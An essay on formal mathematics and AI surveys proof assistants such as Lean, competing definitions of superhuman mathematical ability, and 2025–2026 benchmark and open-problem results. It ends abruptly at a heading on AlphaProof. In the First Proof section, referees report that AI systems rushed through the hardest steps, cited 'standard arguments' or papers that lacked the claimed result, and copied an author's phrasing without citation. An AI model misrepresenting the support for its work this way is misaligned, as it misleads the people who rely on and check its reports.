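# Formal mathematics as a domain for superhuman AI, and whether people can understand the results

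## Formal proofs and the programs that check them

Formal mathematics is mathematics written in a language so precise that a computer program can check every step of an argument. Logicians designed the first such languages in the late nineteenth century, and computer scientists have built working versions since the late 1960s, but for decades few mathematicians used them. Formal mathematics attracted AI researchers because the program can check every attempted proof without a human judge. An AI system can therefore try a proof, learn from the result and try again, much as earlier systems learned to play chess and Go. For that reason, forecasters named mathematics as a likely next field for AI to surpass people.

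### What makes a proof formal

Every line of a formal proof is either an axiom or the result of applying an inference rule to earlier lines. Axioms are statements accepted without proof, and inference rules are fixed patterns for getting new statements from old ones. The best-known rule, modus ponens, allows one to infer "q" from "p implies q" and "p". A machine can check a formal proof by carefully comparing patterns, without any understanding of what the lines mean.

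Proofs in journals and textbooks are informal. They mix ordinary language with symbols and leave out routine steps that a trained reader can supply. *Formally Verified Mathematics*, a survey in the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery, describes a referee's task as judging whether such a proof could in principle be written out formally. Referees and authors sometimes misjudge this. In 1983 Daniel Gorenstein announced that mathematicians had finished classifying the finite simple groups, the building blocks of a large part of algebra. He did not know that the argument had a gap, which stayed open until 2001 and took a 1,221-page proof to fill.

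A proof assistant is software that people or AI systems use to write and check formal proofs. Most recent AI results use one called Lean, which the computer scientist Leonardo de Moura began at Microsoft Research in 2013. Lean users usually write tactics, which are commands that each carry out a larger move, such as an induction or a simplification, and Lean works out the individual inference steps. A separate and much smaller program inside Lean, the kernel, then checks those steps. Users also draw on Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems that human reviewers approve before they are added.

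### The same proof in English and in Lean

Here is an informal proof that the sum of two even numbers is even. *Let a and b be even, so that a = 2r and b = 2s for some whole numbers r and s. Then a + b = 2r + 2s = 2(r + s), which is twice a whole number.*

The Lean version below adapts an example from *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, the standard tutorial by Avigad, de Moura and colleagues. Lean ignores anything after two dashes on a line, so the informal proof can appear beside the formal one.

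```
def IsEven (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k  -- even: twice some k

theorem even_add_even (a b : Nat)
    (ha : IsEven a) (hb : IsEven b) :          -- let a and b be even
    IsEven (a + b) := by                       -- claim: a + b is even
  obtain ⟨r, hr⟩ := ha                         -- so a = 2r
  obtain ⟨s, hs⟩ := hb                         -- and b = 2s
  refine ⟨r + s, ?_⟩                           -- try r + s as the half
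  rw [hr, hs, Nat.mul_add]                     -- 2r + 2s = 2(r + s)
```

The top line defines a number n as even if there exists a k with n = 2k. `Nat` stands for the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, `Prop` marks the result as a statement that can be true or false, and `∃` means "there exists".

The theorem takes two numbers, a and b, and two assumptions, labeled `ha` and `hb`. The conclusion comes after the last colon, on its own line, and `by` marks the start of the tactics. From there, Lean displays the current goal, which starts as `IsEven (a + b)`.

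A proof that a is even has to contain a particular number and a proof that a is twice that number. The `obtain` tactic unpacks the two, calling the number r and the equation `hr`, and the next line does the same for b. The `refine` tactic supplies r + s as the number whose double is a + b, and the question mark postpones the proof that it works. The goal is now the equation a + b = 2(r + s). The `rw` tactic, short for "rewrite", replaces a by 2r and b by 2s and multiplies out the right-hand side with `Nat.mul_add`, a library theorem stating that k(m + n) = km + kn. Both sides are now 2r + 2s, and `rw` closes the goal because they are identical.

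These commands are instructions for building the formal proof, which is a single expression called the proof term. Lean builds this term as the tactics run and passes it to the kernel. Lean treats every statement as a type and every proof of it as an expression of that type. Checking a proof is therefore essentially type checking, as *Formal Mathematical Reasoning* (Yang, Poesia and colleagues, 2024) explains. Many programming languages use the same sort of test to stop a programmer from adding a number to a word.

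Here the kernel requires an expression with two parts, a natural number and a proof that a + b is twice that number. It checks that r + s is a natural number, given that r and s are. It then checks that each replacement in the equation is justified by `hr` or `hs`, and that `Nat.mul_add` is used with specific values for k, m and n. It does not recheck the proof of `Nat.mul_add`, because it has already accepted that theorem and a proof term refers to earlier theorems by name. According to the course notes *Lecture 4 — Introduction to Lean*, reusing theorems this way makes a library of 283,000 theorems feasible.

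A bug in Lean's `rw` tactic could produce a faulty proof term, but the kernel would then reject it. Programmers can therefore add elaborate automation to Lean without enlarging the part that everyone has to trust. The developers' guide *What is the kernel?* gives this as the reason for keeping the kernel small and separate. In HOL Light, an older proof assistant, the trusted core is about 400 lines long.

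Mathlib has its own definition of "even". It counts n as even if n = r + r for some r, as the Berlin research institute ZIB (2024) notes in a walk-through of the same theorem. The two definitions pick out the same numbers, so the choice makes no difference here, but a reader who wants to know what a formal theorem means has to look up the definitions behind it. ZIB also shows how much work the library can save, since a search command built into Mathlib found a one-line proof.

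### Checking, finding and translating

A headline that a computer has "proved" a theorem can refer to any of three quite different jobs.

A proof checker takes a finished formal proof and either accepts it or returns an error message. Adam Marblestone, a board member of the organisation that develops Lean, compares this in the magazine Asterisk to clicking a "verify" button.

Someone looking for a proof starts with only the statement and has to think of r + s. When a program does this, it is usually called automated theorem proving. In principle, a program could go through all possible proofs in order of length and check each one. This crude search will find a proof if one exists and otherwise run forever, and Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed that no program can decide in every case which will happen. Practical provers search far more selectively. In 1996 William McCune's program EQP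 settled the Robbins conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since the 1930s. Liu's *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) still classes that success as more or less brute force, since the program contributed speed and no new idea. *Formally Verified Mathematics* saw "little realistic hope" that automated provers would routinely prove anything of real depth, a judgement that AI systems had overturned by 2026.

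Translating existing informal mathematics requires supplying the steps that the author skipped and choosing the right formal definitions. When an AI system does this, researchers call it autoformalisation. The kernel catches mistakes in a translated proof, but it cannot catch a mistake in a translated statement. If the definition above had mistakenly read `n = 3 * k`, the same four tactics would have worked, and Lean would have certified a fact about multiples of three under the name `IsEven`. The Lean reference manual states that Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that it is the statement somebody meant.

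Modern systems often combine the three jobs. One example is AlphaProof, the Google DeepMind system that reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. In Marblestone's account of its training, a language model translated natural-language mathematics into Lean, AlphaProof searched for proofs, and Lean rejected the attempts that failed.

### From Automath to Mathlib

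Formal proof is older than the computer. Gottlob Frege published a formal system for arithmetic in 1893, and in 1903 Bertrand Russell showed that it was inconsistent. Better systems followed, and in 1931 Kurt Gödel wrote that the most comprehensive of them covered every method of proof then used in mathematics. He then showed that they still leave some questions undecided. Nobody expected to write real mathematics in such systems. The mathematicians who published as Nicolas Bourbaki made formal set theory the official basis of their treatises, but they immediately abandoned full formalisation because even the tiniest proof would need several hundred signs.

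Computers could do the tedious work of checking formal proofs. Nicolaas de Bruijn's Automath, one of the earliest proof assistants, appeared in the late 1960s, and by 1977 a doctoral student had used it to formalise an entire textbook on the construction of the real numbers. Andrzej Trybulec's Mizar, from 1973, accepted proofs in a language close to ordinary mathematical prose. Robin Milner's LCF, from 1972, introduced a design with a small trusted core, which many later systems copied. Coq and Isabelle, both from the 1980s, became the main proof assistants of the following decades, and in 2005 Coq checked a proof of the four-colour theorem.

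The Kepler conjecture gave mathematicians a practical reason to care about formal proofs. It states that no arrangement of equal spheres fills space more densely than the way grocers stack oranges. In 1998 Thomas Hales, working with Samuel Ferguson, produced a proof with 300 pages of mathematics and calculations done by about 40,000 lines of code. The *Annals of Mathematics* appointed twelve referees. After four years they said they were "99% certain" the proof was correct, and the editor, Robert MacPherson, wrote that they had run out of energy for the problem. The journal published the proof anyway and stopped trying to check computer code in future submissions.

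Hales wanted a better verdict than that and set out to formalise the whole argument, in a project he called Flyspeck. The calculations were a large part of the difficulty. One step listed every member of a family of combinatorial structures, another established bounds on many systems of linear constraints, and a third verified roughly 1,000 nonlinear inequalities. For the bounds and the inequalities, Hales's team used fast, unverified code to search for a certificate, a small piece of data from which the result follows easily, and then built a formal proof from the certificate. The search did not have to be reliable, because only the result had to pass the check. Hales had estimated that the project would take twenty person-years, and he later suspected it had taken more. The team completed the formal proof in August 2014.

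Georges Gonthier's group formalised the Feit–Thompson theorem, a result about finite groups whose original proof filled 255 journal pages. Fifteen researchers worked on the formalisation over six years and wrote about 150,000 lines of Coq. They found many errors and gaps in the texts they worked from, but none invalidated the proof.

Most mathematicians stayed away from proof assistants largely because formalising a proof took so long. The survey *Formally Verified Mathematics* estimated that an expert in ideal circumstances could formalise half a page to a page of a serious text in a long day, and that a poor choice of definition or a lemma missing from the library could add hours. It predicted that proof assistants would not attract mathematicians until formal checking took about as long as writing a paper up or refereeing it. Another obstacle was the nature of formal proofs. William Thurston,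 one of the leading geometers of the twentieth century, thought formalisation worthwhile, but he insisted that the proofs people can understand and check for themselves are "what is most important to us" and are quite different from formal ones.

Mathlib reduced the work of formalising mathematics by letting everyone reuse what any contributor had formalised. Contributors started the library in July 2017, according to the timeline on the Lean FRO's *About* page. Well-known mathematicians began to take part. At the end of 2020 Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist, challenged the community to formalise a difficult theorem that he and Dustin Clausen had proved, and a team led by Johan Commelin did so in Lean. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* attributes part of the appeal to a "trust bottleneck": no researcher can personally check every result that new work depends on, so people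 rely on authors they know and journals they trust. They can accept a formal proof from a stranger without relying on the author's reputation.

Yang and colleagues counted 161,483 theorems in Mathlib in 2024. A later count in Rothgang's *Introduction to Mathlib* gives 285,000 theorems, many automatically generated, and 770 contributors. The library passed two million lines on 28 October 2025, as van Doorn announced on the community's forum (*2 million*, 2025). Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, replied that he had heard over 300,000 of those lines were blank. By then AI systems had begun to take over the writing of formal proofs. Buzzard's project to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem began in December 2023, and in September 2026 Anthropic announced a Lean formalisation of the theorem.

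### Two questions

People expected mathematics to follow chess and Go as a field where AI surpasses humans because formal systems resemble board games. Yang and colleagues point out that both have fixed rules and legal moves, and that a program can tell when the goal has been reached. They also note that mathematics, unlike a board game, has infinitely many positions and moves. Each premise of the argument has to be examined to judge how much this difference matters and whether reliable proof checking is enough for an AI system to surpass the best mathematicians.

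The other question, Thurston's, is whether people can understand why a theorem is true, and it has become more pressing. In November 2026 the first proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed, came out as a Lean file with a short explanatory note and no conventional paper. Liu gives its length as about 17 million lines, more than eight times the length of Mathlib a year earlier. A kernel can check a file of that size, but whether people can come to understand why the hypothesis is true remains an open question.

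## What counts as superhuman in mathematics, and how far AI has come

Anyone who calls an AI system superhuman at mathematics has to say at which task, because mathematicians don't compete in matches as chess and Go players do. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the leading Go player Lee Sedol in 2016, everyone could see what the machine did better than a person. Mathematicians work on different problems, sometimes for years and often in groups, and part of their job is deciding which problems deserve the effort. People have proposed at least four tasks for judging whether an AI system is superhuman at mathematics.

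### Four definitions

In a mathematics contest, an AI system can be scored against human opponents. At the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), school students have nine hours over two days to solve six problems worth seven points each. A system that outscored every contestant would be superhuman at the Olympiad, just as Deep Blue was at chess. But contest problems have fairly short solutions that the setters already know, while a researcher can't be sure that a problem has such a solution.

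Sanjeev Arora, a computer scientist at Princeton, has suggested counting theorems instead, so that an AI mathematician would be superhuman if it proved more of them than people have. Formal proof makes such a count practical, because a kernel can check every proof. It also makes the count easy to inflate, because a program could quickly pass the human total by printing 1 + 1 = 2, 1 + 2 = 3 and so on, each with its proof. The count is meaningful only if it is limited to theorems that mathematicians care about, and someone has to judge which those are.

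In *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation*, the alignment researcher Jacob Hilton calls an AI system "vastly superhuman" if it can formally prove or disprove, within a couple of hours, any mathematical statement that a human mathematician could have settled informally in about ten years. The system has to do this in every field, so one impressive proof would not be enough. Nobody can test this directly, because nobody knows what a mathematician would have found in ten years. The closest substitute is to test the system on problems that people have solved but not published.

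All three definitions take the questions as given. A commenter on Hilton's post objected that, for some mathematicians, the bottleneck is deciding what to prove. The organisers of First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on research mathematics, similarly hold that finding good conjectures, definitions and frameworks is at least as important as proving the conjectures (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof Second Batch*). The most demanding definition therefore requires AI to exceed people at all of mathematics, including posing problems and building theories. Abouzaid and colleagues say they have no concrete proposal for an experiment that would measure this.

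A system could meet one of these definitions and fail another. If it proved many theorems in combinatorics but was useless in geometry, it might satisfy Arora's count but not Hilton's standard. It could also answer every question Hilton has in mind without ever posing an interesting one.

### Why people who agree on the facts disagree on the label

Terence Tao's *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026), an essay that grew out of a lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians, contains what Tao calls the AI Capability Conjecture. It predicts that AI will soon manage some research-level tasks in some fields, for some amount of money, with some help from people, some success rate and some standard of quality. Tao leaves each "some" unspecified, so the strength of the claim depends on how the reader fills them in. A modest version was arguably true in 1996, when the program EQP settled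 the Robbins conjecture, while an ambitious version is close to Hilton's standard.

A model's measured success rate depends on how many attempts it gets. *TCSAlgBench* (2026) reports results on 398 research-level proof challenges from theoretical computer science. OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol solved 23 of them (5.8%) in a single run, and 55 (13.8%) at least once over ten runs. The single-run figure is the better measure for someone who wants a dependable assistant, but someone who wants a theorem can use the ten-run figure if they have a program to pick out the correct attempt.

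Results also depend on how much is spent. In *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a benchmark of 68 open conjectures, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two with one attempt at each under a fixed budget, and five with further attempts and larger budgets. It resolved one conjecture in all four attempts, at a cost of $154 to $249 each time. It resolved another in one attempt out of three, which took 41 hours and cost $617.

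Companies often don't report these parameters. Tao complains that much of the public evidence has a severe reporting bias because people announce successes but not failures. He adds that the number of attempts, the computing power and the human help frequently go undisclosed. In August 2026 OpenAI published solutions to, or substantial progress on, ten long-standing open problems and put the cost at under $2,000 each. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. Without that number, nobody can calculate the average cost of a solution.

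Reactions to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis focused on different parameters. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on 20 November 2026 that he had found the proof together with Claude, the company's AI model. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude* (2026), focused on supervision and concluded that current AI could not have done it alone. Grey Enlightenment's blog post *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) focused on cost, since Alpöge works at a company with enormous computing resources and did not disclose how much he used. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted at length in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), focused on the task, which he described as the challenge people had most often named in advance as a warning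 sign of dangerously advanced AI. These judgements are compatible, and none settles whether the word "superhuman" applies.

### Contest results

In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six Olympiad problems, scoring 35 out of 42, enough for a gold medal. It wrote its proofs in ordinary language within the contest's time limits. Three former medallists, rather than the Olympiad's own markers, graded them. The Decoder reported complaints from critics that OpenAI had disclosed little about the model's design, training data or cost. Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think got the same score, which Liu notes was officially certified.

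Dozens of students win gold each year, and a handful solved all six problems in 2025, so neither system had yet outperformed the best contestants. Within a year, AI systems were proving results that professional mathematicians had tried and failed to prove, so the Olympiad was no longer an informative test and researchers needed harder ones.

### Problems that people have solved but not published

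First Proof began as an informal experiment in February 2026, when eleven mathematicians released ten lemmas from their current research and gave anyone a week to prove them. The mathematicians had kept their own proofs offline. OpenAI's internal model solved about five of the lemmas, according to Liu, and most assessors accepted six solutions from Google DeepMind's research agent Aletheia. Nobody checked how much help the systems had from people. *First Proof* (2026) describes the exercise as a test of "the final and most well-specified stage" of research, in which mathematicians already understand the question and the framework around it.

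The organisers ran all of the second batch themselves. They collected ten problems from different fields, each with an unpublished human proof of at most eight pages. Contributors first tried their problems on several public models with a 30-minute limit. Two candidate problems were dropped after a model found a quick solution using published work, and the models solved none of the ten that remained. The final set was therefore harder for AI than a random sample of short lemmas would have been.

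Four systems then took the test between 28 May and 1 June 2026. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. The other three were harnesses, which are programs that call existing models many times, split up the problem and check intermediate work. Academic teams built them, one in Zurich and Aarhus, one at UCLA and one at Princeton. Each system had 24 hours for all ten problems and no contact with a person. Thirty specialists refereed the 39 anonymous solutions as they would for a journal, with at least two referees for each.

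Four systems together produced passing solutions to seven of the ten problems, meaning solutions that the editors judged essentially flawless or in need of only minor revisions. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports that the best single system got six or seven right. On two further problems, at least one system had a promising approach that would have needed substantial repair. All four failed on the remaining problem, from metric geometry.

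Contributors had estimated in advance how much work their problems took, so the results are a small test of Hilton's idea of measuring difficulty in human time. The metric geometry problem had taken Larry Guth about two weeks, spending a third of his working time on it. A problem about random heat flow had taken three mathematicians four to five weeks, yet one system solved it by a different route that impressed the referees. Richard Schwartz's problem was a variant of a conjecture about paper Möbius bands that had been open for almost 50 years and that he had worked on intermittently for about four years. Three systems solved the variant, all by adapting his published proof of the original. Closeness to existing literature seems to have mattered more than the hours a person would need, although ten problems are too few to establish this.

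Referees also found that the systems tended to explain routine steps in careful detail and rush through the hardest ones, sometimes citing "standard arguments" or a paper that did not contain the claimed result. Some solutions to Schwartz's problem copied phrases and labels from his earlier paper without citing it.

The third batch, in October 2026, used problems with proofs of up to twelve pages and penalised wrong answers. According to First Proof's press release (2026), ProofCouncil, the harness from Zurich and Aarhus, solved nine of the ten problems, and GPT-6 Astra on its own solved seven. Every problem was solved by at least one system. The full run cost $1,888 for ProofCouncil, down from $3,200 in the second batch, and $36 for GPT-6 Astra, compared with $117 for OpenAI's model then. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026)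 lists four correct answers for the harness MerLean and three for Anthropic's Siege, which declined to answer five questions. A system that ran on Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, solved none.

The improvement between batches is hard to measure because both the problems and the scoring rules changed. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of the field, advises against pooling the two for this reason. The level of performance is still informative. For $36 and without human help, a public model could prove seven of ten new research lemmas from fields as far apart as topology and statistics, a broader range than any single mathematician is likely to cover in a day.

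Hilton's standard is much stricter than this test. It allows two hours, requires a formal proof and covers anything a person could do in ten years. First Proof allowed a day, accepted informal proofs and used problems with short solutions. The best public systems missed some of the ten problems, so by October they had not met even this easier form of the standard, though the leading companies had stronger models that they did not submit.

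### Open problems by the hundred

OpenAI began training one of those models on 28 August 2026. It reported in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that the model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems by 21 September. On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. The number of problems depends on how one groups the results, and *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites Quanta Magazine's count of 377.

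OpenAI disclosed that the model had tried about 4,000 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) found that OpenAI claimed full solutions for 63% of the 372 problems in the release and special cases for another 27%. The model thus made progress on about 9% of the problems it tried and fully solved about 6%. The paper contrasts this with a 45% rate from an earlier OpenAI announcement. Only 78 of the results were counterexamples. Most of the rest were general arguments that prove or refute a statement about infinitely many cases, which a search for a single example cannot supply.

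People contributed little to the individual proofs. Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most came from a single prompt to a single agent. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues convert very roughly to $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost about as much as successful ones, each result cost closer to eleven times that, including the failures. OpenAI released the prompts for only ten of the proofs.

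The results varied in quality. By 10 October, 42% of them had a complete Lean proof. OpenAI had withdrawn three manuscripts and repaired fourteen others, which Leech and colleagues regard as normal at the frontier of mathematics. Liu, who helped develop the checking agent OSVerify, reports that it found mistakes that OpenAI's own model had overlooked in eleven of the preprints.

The best results would have made any mathematician's career. One concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros govern how regularly the primes are spaced. The zeros that matter all lie in a vertical strip with real parts between 0 and 1, and the Riemann hypothesis is that their real parts all equal 1/2. Mathematicians had previously ruled out zeros only in a thin region at the strip's edge, which keeps narrowing farther along the strip. OpenAI's model proved that none of these zeros has a real part above 7/8 or,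 by symmetry, below 1/8. OpenAI acknowledged that this proof did not come from its standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues infer that it took far more than three hours of computation.

The release's score on Arora's count depends on which results are included. Stanislaw Ulam estimated in the 1970s that mathematicians were publishing about 200,000 theorems a year, and a few hundred AI results are a tiny fraction of that. AI looks much stronger if only important open problems count. Leech and colleagues credit the release with solving 90 of the "top 500" open problems in mathematics, on a list ranked by AI systems. If every formally proved lemma counts, AI may already be ahead of people, since the 17 million lines of the Riemann proof probably contain more lemmas than all of Mathlib.

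### Famous problems

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for solving each of seven Millennium Prize Problems. One concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The question is whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down in finite time, for example by reaching infinite speed. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that it can.

*On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account, which begins on 1 September with a rumour that someone had resolved two Millennium problems. The company then set its new model to work on all the Millennium problems still open and a few other important questions. The agents reached the Navier–Stokes proof after 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to translate it into Lean. *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* (The Straits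 Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI used 10,000 agents. *OpenAI's secret model settles a $1M math problem* (ClawBeat, 2026) relays the company's estimate that the computation cost millions of dollars.

It is harder to say how much people contributed. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Alpöge had worked on related problems for almost a year, building on a programme started by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. They had much help from Claude and from OpenAI's coding tool Codex, and made a breakthrough on 15 August. Buckmaster complained that OpenAI's team sent its first prompt only after news of this work had reached the company, and that OpenAI did not answer when he asked whether it had trained the model on his Codex sessions. Even if it had not, OpenAI knew that a solution was probably within reach. A commenter on Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) argued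 that this matters a great deal, because a known path shrinks the search and lets a company "drop a bunch of AI agents" on it.

Mathematicians also disagreed about which problem OpenAI had solved. Its proof allows a smooth external force to act on the fluid. The official prize statement permits such a force, but Liu regards the version without one as the real Millennium problem and the forced version as much easier and less interesting. Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a proof of the unforced version on 20 November, again with heavy use of AI and a Lean formalisation, but Liu notes that they had not yet released the numerical part. Tao (2026) explains in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that they followed one of the routes experts had expected to work. They numerically built an approximate solution that repeats itself at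 ever smaller scales, then proved that an exact solution lies close to it.

Alpöge announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis on the same day, and the Lean and Mathlib communities confirmed a day later that the formal proof was correct. Alpöge's statement, which Mowshowitz quotes at length, gives the fullest description of who did what. Alpöge had the idea of combining two methods that had worked in a simpler setting, and steered the work towards a situation where they might work again. Then, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line."

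He gives one example of Claude's part. Mathematicians had long known how to prove an analogue of the hypothesis in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. One such proof, by Sergei Stepanov, relies on multiplicity, meaning how many times a function vanishes at the same point. Differentiating the function can detect multiplicity, but nobody can differentiate a whole number. In place of differentiation, Alpöge and Claude used a chain of theta lifts, which are operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Claude proposed that the chain's length should grow with the numbers under study, reaching √X for numbers up to X. Alpöge expected this line to make his colleagues "fall out of their chairs".

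According to Torres's summary, Quanta Magazine describes months of repeated, expert-guided work and contrasts it with the single prompts behind OpenAI's October results. Alpöge's own timeline is shorter, running from a result that OpenAI announced on 6 October to the generalised hypothesis on 16 November. Alpöge works for the company that makes Claude, and he is an exceptional number theorist whose contribution can't be separated from the result. The proof shows what AI can do when working with such a mathematician, but it does not meet Hilton's standard, under which a user hands over the problem and waits. The problem was still far harder than one that would take one person ten years, since generations of mathematicians had tried to prove the hypothesis.

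Two more results followed within a fortnight. On 23 November Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, both with Lean versions, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The determinant and the permanent are two numbers computed from a square table of entries, and their formulas differ only in some plus and minus signs. The determinant is easy to compute even for a large table. The new proofs show that any method of computing the permanent using only additions and multiplications needs a number of steps that grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the table. Computer scientists had suspected this since the late 1970s.

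GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) reports that an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture in six papers dated 4 December, with a Lean proof of the main result. The model constructed "exotic" spheres, which can be matched continuously but not smoothly with the ordinary four-dimensional sphere. Grigori Perelman's proof of 2002–2003 addressed a different question about three dimensions.

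P versus NP, which asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check, was still open in early December. VP ≠ VNP is an algebraic counterpart and does not settle it. Lance Fortnow, who wrote the post on Computational Complexity, expects any proof to be surprising because the usual tools will not work. Commenters on the blog argued in September that AI had no path to follow, since nobody had made significant progress in over 40 years on showing that general circuits need many steps. VP ≠ VNP is a result of that kind for circuits that add and multiply, which weakens their argument somewhat.

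The Hodge conjecture and the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, both Millennium problems, were also open. Alpöge and Claude had found a counterexample in July 2026 that disproves the Jacobian conjecture, which is about polynomial maps, in every dimension from three upwards. But Liu writes that the two-dimensional case, which experts care about most, remains wide open.

### Posing problems and building theories

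Tao treats theory building as separate from problem solving and at least as significant. There is much less evidence about how well AI can build theories, and most of it comes from problems that people had posed, such as the Riemann hypothesis, VP ≠ VNP and the smooth Poincaré conjecture. The systems that answered these questions had learned from theories that mathematicians had spent centuries building and rebuilding.

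Some of the proofs contain new ideas. In May 2026 an OpenAI model used methods from algebraic number theory to disprove a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how often the same distance can occur between points in the plane. Liu writes that many mathematicians thought the result worthy of a top journal because the method was new. Liu also describes how the proving agent Pharos created a framework to unify two problems, though Liu worked on Pharos and is not a neutral judge. The October result about the zeta function looks less original. Leech and colleagues note that the manuscript contains a new sieve, a tool for estimating how many numbers remain after a series of exclusions, but that its stated contribution is making two existing methods compatible.

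A discussion under Fortnow's post shows what mathematicians are looking for. One commenter wrote that OpenAI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem without advancing the science, and another asked whether Perelman had done any more than that. The reply was that Perelman had introduced techniques for understanding and controlling Ricci flow, a way of gradually smoothing out a curved space, and that others have since applied them elsewhere. If proofs are judged by whether their techniques prove useful elsewhere, it was too early in December 2026 to judge ones that were a few weeks old.

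A small example from October distinguishes more clearly between posing a statement and proving it. *Solution of Laczkovich's Lipschitz mapping problem* (2026) reports that a mathematician working on mappings that do not stretch distances too far asked GPT-6 Astra for lower bounds on a certain quantity. The model did not come up with the bound that the mathematician had found earlier that year without AI, which had been essential for formulating one of the paper's theorems. When the mathematician supplied the bound as a statement, the model proved it. It also found the key argument for the theorem.

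## The argument from automatic checking

In most fields, somebody has to judge whether an AI system's work is good. Marblestone points out in Asterisk that companies can pay people to rate a language model's answers, but people and money are limited. Companies can also train a second model to imitate the raters, but its ratings are imperfect. In formal mathematics, a proof checker can test whether proofs are correct, and it can do so millions of times.

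The argument that AI would surpass people at mathematics has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A program can score any attempted formal proof without a person's help.
2. An AI system can get better at proving theorems by learning from those scores.
3. The system can have as many practice problems as it needs.
4. Its skill is therefore not limited by the quality of human examples, and it can improve past the level of the best mathematicians.

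Marblestone describes a diagram by David Pfau, a researcher at DeepMind, that explains why mathematics looked special. A system can improve by playing against itself, which works in closed worlds such as board games, or by imitating a huge number of human examples, as language models do. Mathematics allows both, because it has a strict test of correctness and a large literature. In 2020 Christian Szegedy, then at Google, proposed a way to combine them. An AI system would translate the literature into a formal language, and translating the results back into English would expose mistakes. The formal versions would then be used to train a prover, with a proof checker grading its output.

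Even if all three premises are true, they remove only one obstacle. A system with a perfect checker and unlimited practice could still stop improving, just as most people who play chess all their lives never become grandmasters. The argument was persuasive because a program had already become superhuman at board games.

### How AlphaZero learned chess

That program was DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi from the rules alone. It began with random play and used no human games (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*).

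AlphaZero consists of a neural network and a search procedure. For any position, the network gives each legal move a probability and predicts the result of the game, where −1 is a loss, 0 a draw and +1 a win. The search uses these numbers to look ahead, concentrating on the moves that seem most promising, and arrives at its own move probabilities, which are usually better than the network's. AlphaZero chooses moves for both sides in this way until the game ends. The training procedure then adjusts the network to make the following quantity smaller:

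(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

Here v is the result the network predicted and z is the actual result, so (z − v)² is large when the prediction was badly wrong. The middle term is large when the network's move probabilities, p, are far from those produced by the search, π. The last term discourages very large values of the network's parameters, θ.

In this way the network learns to guess immediately the moves that it previously needed a search to find. The next search starts from better guesses and finds better moves, which gives the network something new to learn. After four hours of training, AlphaZero was stronger than Stockfish, a leading chess program. The fully trained version lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish, although it examined only 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million.

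### Why proving differs from playing

AlphaZero plays against itself, so its opponent improves as it does, and the games stay close enough to be instructive. In mathematics, a theorem does not become harder as the prover improves, so a prover that practises on the same easy theorems soon has nothing left to learn from them.

A chess game also always has a result, while an unsuccessful search for a proof runs out of time. Lean can confirm that each tactic is legal, but not that it makes progress toward a proof. In the earlier proof that the sum of two even numbers is even, the key step was to propose r + s as half of a + b. If a system proposed r instead, Lean would accept the tactic without warning and display the new goal a + b = 2r, which is false unless b is zero.

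Another difference is that every game of chess starts from the same position, and self-play reaches all the others from there. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) note in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* that proving has no universal starting point, so somebody has to supply a large and varied collection of statements to prove.

Proving a theorem is easier than playing chess in that a chess player has to commit to a move and deal with the reply, while a prover can leave any line of attack and return to it later. Hubert and colleagues compare proving to a single-player game in a perfect simulator.

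### AlphaProof, step by step

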